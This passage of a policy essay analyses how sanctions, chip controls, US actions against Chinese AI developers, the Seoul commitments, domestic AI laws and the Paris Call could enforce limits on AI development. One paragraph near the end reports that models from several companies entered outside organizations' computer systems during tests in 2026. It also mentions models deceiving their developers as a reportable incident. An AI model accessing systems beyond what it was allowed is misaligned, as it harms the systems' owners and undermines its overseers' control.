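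They model this as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does, but should race if the other races. In their example both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to give the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint best in every case and contradict their description.)

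Let r be the chance that the other state holds back, and W the value of winning the race alone. Holding back is worth 10 × r, and racing is worth W × r + 1 × (1 − r). Holding back is at least as good when

r ≥ 1 / (11 − W).

If W is 2, a state should hold back when it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even imperfect monitoring would be enough, and that fear of the conflict a race would cause may be all the enforcement an agreement needs.

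The result depends on W, the value of winning, being very low. If W is 8, the state needs at least a 33 percent chance that its rival will hold back. If W is 10, it has to be certain. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma, and the state will race unless it expects a penalty. Much of the disagreement about enforcement is therefore about W. A government would put W far above 10 if it were sure it could control superintelligence, and near zero if it expected to lose control.

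Katzke and Futerman recognise that fear alone doesn't stop a race. In another of their examples, American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but that holding back gives China a 20 percent chance of building it first. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Their case for an agreement depends on leaders changing their minds, which would also reduce the need for sanctions.

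### Speed

A state can complete a breach of an AI agreement before it feels the effects of sanctions. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months. Sanctions that governments imposed in the 2010s and later lifted lasted 2.7 years on average. The European Union's oil embargo on Russia took effect more than nine months after the invasion of Ukraine.

A state that already has a data centre could move much faster. With 100,000 H100s running at half speed, it would pass the MIRI ceiling in about six hours and reach a hundred times that ceiling in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that the time between a decision to cheat and a dangerous result could be short. To lengthen it, they considered having states destroy existing chips, since a cheater might then need ten years or more to rebuild the industry. They chose to rely on inspectors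 instead because chips have so many harmless uses.

A rule like the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal could bring sanctions into force without a new vote, but it would not make them hurt any sooner. Slow sanctions can still deter a state that expects to suffer for years afterwards, but only if the states imposing them can still punish it once it has what it wanted.

Sanctions are more likely to work against the steps that come before a breach than against the breach itself. Building a large data centre takes months and shows up in satellite images. Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear programmes. Members could agree in advance on penalties for turning inspectors away or moving chips without notice, which would take effect while the violator still had something to lose by continuing.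 Only inspectors already in a data centre would be likely to notice a six-hour run in time.

Once an AI project is close to success, a government is more likely to use something faster than sanctions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which states slow each other down by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. This approach needs no agreement or coalition, but rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in that world as high.

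### Stakes

In the formula from the first section, a state benefits from a breach when its gain G is greater than p × C, the chance that sanctions arrive and last multiplied by their cost. Even sanctions by the widest coalitions in Drezner's data cost their targets less than 4 percent of national income. A government that expected AI to bring it lasting military dominance, or to prevent a rival's, would accept that loss. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that no realistic commitment between states could outweigh their survival.

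A decisive lead would also lower p. Few governments would keep up sanctions against a country that could disable their armies. Sanctions also normally depend on the target still wanting something from the senders after the breach, and a country that far ahead might not need their trade.

Not everyone expects one state to gain a decisive lead through AI. Katzke and Futerman explain that this would require a very sudden leap in ability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as electricity did, rivals can keep up, and the leader gains an ordinary advantage in trade and weapons. Sanctions of ordinary size could outweigh that gain, so they are better suited to this milder case than to the decisive lead that worries MIRI.

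A modest penalty could deter small breaches, because a training run slightly above the ceiling gains a state little. If members let such a run pass, the next one can be a little larger, which is the salami tactic Schelling described. A numerical ceiling makes this harder than a vague ban on dangerous AI would, because any run is either above the limit or not.

### Leverage over chips

Withholding chips makes a breach more expensive and also reduces G, because it takes away part of what the violator needs to carry out the breach. Scher and colleagues describe a supply chain that few countries could copy in secret. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips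 need.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply would leave it with the chips it already has. If a country replaces a quarter of its chips every year, it still has three quarters of them a year after its supply stops. That is plenty for one forbidden training run, but not for a race that lasts several years.

The countries that control the chip supply have different interests, as the American restrictions on China have shown. In October 2022 the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on its own, while Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling rival equipment. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to similar limits in early 2023 under American pressure, and their rules took effect between July and September. ASML still made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, and the United States kept pressing the Dutch government to stop the company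 from servicing machines there. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and needed American exemptions to keep equipping their factories there.

The United States has also put its own sales first. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Allies that had given up Chinese business at Washington's request had reason to question why they had done so. Drezner found the same kind of backsliding in older coalitions, but in this case it was by the state leading the coalition.

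If China expects limits on its chip purchases to last, other states have less left to threaten it with, and China has a strong motive to build its own industry. Scher and colleagues note that China's domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. Under their draft agreement, members could normally buy chips from one another, so joining would give China a benefit that others could later withdraw. Chipmaking equipment would stay under tighter control, because a state could use it to build an industry and then leave.

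Chips may also matter less over time. Models improve through better training methods as well as more computation, and a chip embargo can't take away methods that researchers already know. Scher and colleagues warn that limiting only methods or only computation would let progress continue through the other. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

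Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that can stay outside inspected sites, could train it in about nine days. This is why the draft restricts research as well as computation. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But a few people working on ordinary computers would be much harder to spot than a data centre, and other governments would struggle to agree on sanctions over what those people might know.

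Chips still matter, and Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state cut off from chips would probably find fewer improvements of its own, but it could still copy those that others published or failed to protect.

### Who would punish the United States or China

If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could probably impose it on every other country. Scher and colleagues expect the two to bring in other countries through benefits, pressure and, where necessary, sanctions. Few governments could afford to lose trade with both. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar arrangement in the Cold War, when each superpower kept its own allies from building nuclear weapons. A country that started a forbidden project would also have trouble finding another country to help it evade sanctions, since the two most able to help would be enforcing them.

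An agreement would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Each has a veto in the Security Council and would have one in the Executive Council that MIRI proposes. The United States also usually organises sanctions, and it runs the export rules that control most of the world's AI chips. If it broke the agreement, other states would have to build a coalition against it without its usual leadership.

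In theory, some states could seriously harm the United States with sanctions. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make things that American AI companies can't quickly replace. But all four rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from a factory in California, so Washington could retaliate against the same supply chain. Experience with Iran isn't encouraging either, since European companies obeyed American sanctions that their own governments opposed.

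China has shown that it can hurt the United States by itself. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of companies it had blacklisted. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. By the end of October the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so an economic threat had made the United States hold back an export control. But this was a trade dispute in which delay did little harm to either side, and a government that thought it was months from superintelligence would have less reason to settle.

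Between the United States and China, the most credible penalty for a violation is that the other side stops complying too. Iklé's objection to penalties that merely restore the earlier situation applies here, and the violator also keeps its head start. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months and recommends letting states withdraw on four months' notice, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Under the draft's 12-month notice period, a compliant state would have to wait while a rival that ignored the rules built a data centre and trained a model.

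A return to racing penalizes a violator only if both governments believe a race is worse than mutual restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a violator that sets off a race gets a payoff of 1 instead of 10, a heavier loss than any trade sanction in the historical record. A government that expects to win the race loses nothing by starting it. To deter that government, the other side would need a way to penalize it alone and at once, such as a key to the violator's chips, and the violator would have had to hand over that key before it decided to cheat.

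## How governments have acted against AI developers

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and governments have started to penalize some of these companies without waiting for an international agreement. A government that objects to a foreign developer's conduct can press the developer's home state to deal with it, or it can act against the company directly.

Pressure on the home state seems to have worked against illegal CFC-11 in China, where Beijing lost little by cracking down on foam makers. But Chinese officials describe the country's AI companies as a national achievement, so asking Beijing to punish one of them starts a dispute between governments.

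Direct measures take away something the company needs. An asset freeze blocks its property in the sanctioning state and usually deters banks elsewhere from dealing with it. An export blacklist cuts it off from suppliers. In March 2025 the United States added about 80 companies to its blacklist, more than 50 of them based in China, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. One was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, which American officials accused of developing large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy denied the accusation. The rule on foreign-made goods that the United States used against Russia also covers companies on the list.

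The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that the US Treasury has no separate sanctions program for AI, but that its existing rules cover AI services like any others. An American company can break these rules by providing a forbidden service through a reseller in Kazakhstan if a customer in Russia ultimately benefits.

A government can also stop its own agencies from buying a company's products, or shut the company out of the country. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added privacy notices and an age check, and the service was back in four weeks. Italy's demand was much easier to meet than most of the American demands of 2026 because it was specific and compliance cost little.

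### The accusation against Moonshot

Distillation means training a new AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but the leading American ones forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

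The White House took up the complaint in April, a few weeks before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Beijing, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter around the world.

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot said K3 came close to Fable, Anthropic's leading model. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology chief, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also accused the company of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering a trade blacklisting and sanctions. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

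The alleged distillation broke Anthropic's terms of service, its contract with its customers. If Moonshot had no right to the chips, that would be a matter of American export controls. Neither the terms of service nor the export controls are rules that a group of states has agreed to keep.

On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Denying distillation while calling it normal is not a very convincing defense. But the startups' objection matters for any threat of sanctions, because blocking K3 would also hurt American companies that build on it.

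On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, set out the accusation at greater length in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. That is a much weaker accusation than saying it ordered them, but it lets Washington hold Beijing partly responsible.

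The American agencies called for a response that included allied nations, but they issued the warning alone. Agencies in Britain, Australia and other allied countries often co-sign American cybersecurity warnings. The warning's immediate recommendations were defensive. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies advised developers to watch for unusual accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

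In late October Steptoe still listed tougher measures against Chinese developers as something the United States might do. K3 was already public, and no asset freeze could recall it. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor as saying that you "can't stop software at the border". The threat of sanctions might still deter, because they could make Moonshot's next model harder to fund and train.

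### Google's trade secrets

The United States sanctioned five Chinese firms tied to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about Google's AI systems while secretly working with two companies in China, and resigned in December 2023. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced Ding to 12 months. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

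On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's startup, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the startup incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. The department accused MiraclePlus of buying a stake in Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing and says nobody contacted it beforehand. If the denial is true, MiraclePlus was sanctioned without having broken the rule, which is the risk that the first section called q.

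This measure rests on the most widely supported rule of the three American measures. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property obliges all members, including China and the United States, to protect trade secrets. But Washington acted under its own 2023 law, on its own judgement of the facts, and nearly three years after Ding left Google. It had used the law only once before, and not against a Chinese company. A company considering a similar theft in 2023 would have had little reason to expect this response.

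China answered a week later with a similar draft law. According to Steptoe, it would let the commerce ministry investigate foreign entities for stealing Chinese trade secrets, then bar them from investing or trading in China and keep their staff out. The ministry could act against a "real threat" before any harm occurred. It could also lift the penalties if the offender stopped or paid compensation, and exempt Chinese companies that needed to keep dealing with it. Both governments therefore treat the theft of trade secrets as punishable, but each wants to decide for itself who is guilty. American companies with business in China now have more to fear from sanctions, which may make Washington slower to use its own law again.

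### DeepSeek and government computers

The Department of Homeland Security published an order on 20 October that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and forbids them to buy any. The secretary signed it on 24 July, two days after the accusation against Moonshot, and it took effect that day, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek's products, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), but Steptoe expects the order to discourage firms that want government contracts from doing so.

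The department issued the order mainly because DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government could demand it, and not to punish DeepSeek for breaking a rule. Several other governments had reached the same conclusion long before. Australia, Italy and Taiwan had banned DeepSeek from government devices by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*, and three South Korean ministries blocked it the same month. The measure that the most other governments have also adopted is therefore the one that enforces no norm. Each government was protecting its own data, and its ban worked whether or not others joined, so free riding was not a problem.

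DeepSeek can also do little to get the order lifted. The order covers products built on its model, even though a copy that runs on an American server need not send anything to China. DeepSeek could in principle fix some of the other problems the department cited, which include security flaws and the risk of inaccurate or harmful answers, but it can't change Chinese law on access to data.

### Whose rule is it?

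The American measures mostly protect American companies' property and the American government's data, rather than a norm that other states share. The three agencies also describe distillation as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", an interest China can't be expected to share. That doesn't make the complaints false. Fake accounts are dishonest, and a developer that can't keep its models from competitors will have less money to spend on new models, including on making them safe.

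Other governments might support a broader complaint about the release of models with dangerous abilities. According to Steptoe, American officials allege that Moonshot and Z.ai now have models with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, hackers anywhere could use it against anyone, so many governments would have a reason to want limits on its release. But a rule limiting such releases would also bind American companies, and Washington hasn't proposed one in these disputes. It has objected to how the Chinese companies got the abilities.

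Unnamed analysts warned in July that threatening Chinese developers could also severely hamper AI safety talks between the US and Chinese governments, Shafaqna English (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry hinted at the same connection when it asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI in the same statement that rejected Washington's accusations.

The threat in July did not stop the talks. Trump and Xi met in September, and afterwards the two sides announced plans for an AI dialogue. The sanctions and the published DeepSeek order came a month later, so the September meeting can't show whether the dialogue will survive them. Steptoe thinks the restrictions could make each side more suspicious or give them something to negotiate about. The second is plausible if Washington is willing to lift the restrictions in exchange for safety limits. Otherwise, agreeing to limits would bring China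 no relief from them.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Governments have also asked developers for promises about safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying at what point the risks from its models would become intolerable and how it would stay below that point. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. One signatory, the Chinese company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), is among the six that the American agencies accuse of distillation.

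The evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it that August. When OpenAI reported on its commitments at the time of the Paris summit, it pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published five months before the Seoul summit.

Companies can easily publish a framework because they choose their own thresholds. Players in the Singapore experiment who set their own limits mostly promised little. Developers can also rewrite a framework later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Companies in a race have good reason to make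 their restraint depend on everyone else's, as the countries in Barrett and Dannenberg's game did. But if they all do so, one company's defection can release the rest from their commitments.

The clearest public accusation of a breach was against Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish any safety information about it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments are voluntary, so the letter could do no more than embarrass Google.

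Baker and colleagues list earlier lapses by leading AI companies, including rushing releases, suppressing whistleblowers and failing to invest in safety as promised. They point out that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to neglect risks that fall on others. In their view, reliable checks on everyone would let a cautious company or country trust that less careful rivals weren't exploiting its caution, and would let the United States replace some of its blanket limits on chip exports with limits on what buyers do with the chips.

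### Penalties in domestic law

Some governments have since written parts of the Seoul promise into law.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU's AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

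California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore be fined, whereas the Seoul commitments carried no fines. The European Commission can fine companies and also order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

The fines vary widely in size. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has $50 billion in annual sales, and that skipping a safety test would let it release a model a month early and raise that month's sales by 1 percent, or about $42 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be imposed. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, so a 3 percent chance of it would be enough to deter the developer.

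California's law also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its rules on individual releases apply only to models above that threshold. As the previous section noted, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, so its rules probably cover some models that California's do not.

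Governments had few penalties that applied to the accidents of 2026, when models made by Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organizations' systems during tests. American federal law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and these companies had not meant their models to do so. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, which include death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count. The owners of the systems could still sue the companies.

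A developer's home government can act much faster than foreign governments can. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to The Standard. The ban can't have been permanent, because Anthropic released a newer Fable in November, but it took away the company's best products, which no foreign sanction had done to Moonshot. The US government could do this because customers reach Fable through servers that Anthropic controls, whereas copies of Moonshot's K3 are on other people's computers.

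### The Paris Call

The newest international promises are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although Bessent, who had threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, took part in the meeting. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders of Britain and Japan also attended, but their governments did not sign.

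The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of its basis. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' known risks, let independent experts test the models, and include a means of shutting them down. Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public collection and improve how they warn each other about serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

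The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it is hard to tell when a signatory has broken its word. The French safety group CeSIA says the call is too weak. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least set a date for the frameworks. The public collection of test results could still help other governments compare what companies promised with what their models do.

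One of the governments' promises, to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, might eventually lead to real penalties. If victims in one country could sue a developer in another, the developer could have to pay damages even if no government was willing to impose sanctions. But courts can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt any company before it had paid for all of it.

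The EU's fines come closest to a joint penalty by several states, since 27 governments wrote the law and the Commission enforces it for all of them. None of the American measures of 2026 was a joint penalty, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call created one.

Governments have also acted separately against the same developer at almost the same time. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after users used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and Britain and the EU opened investigations. xAI restricted the feature, and Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks. The governments needed no prior agreement because most of them already had laws against such images. No comparable body of law exists on how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to stop.
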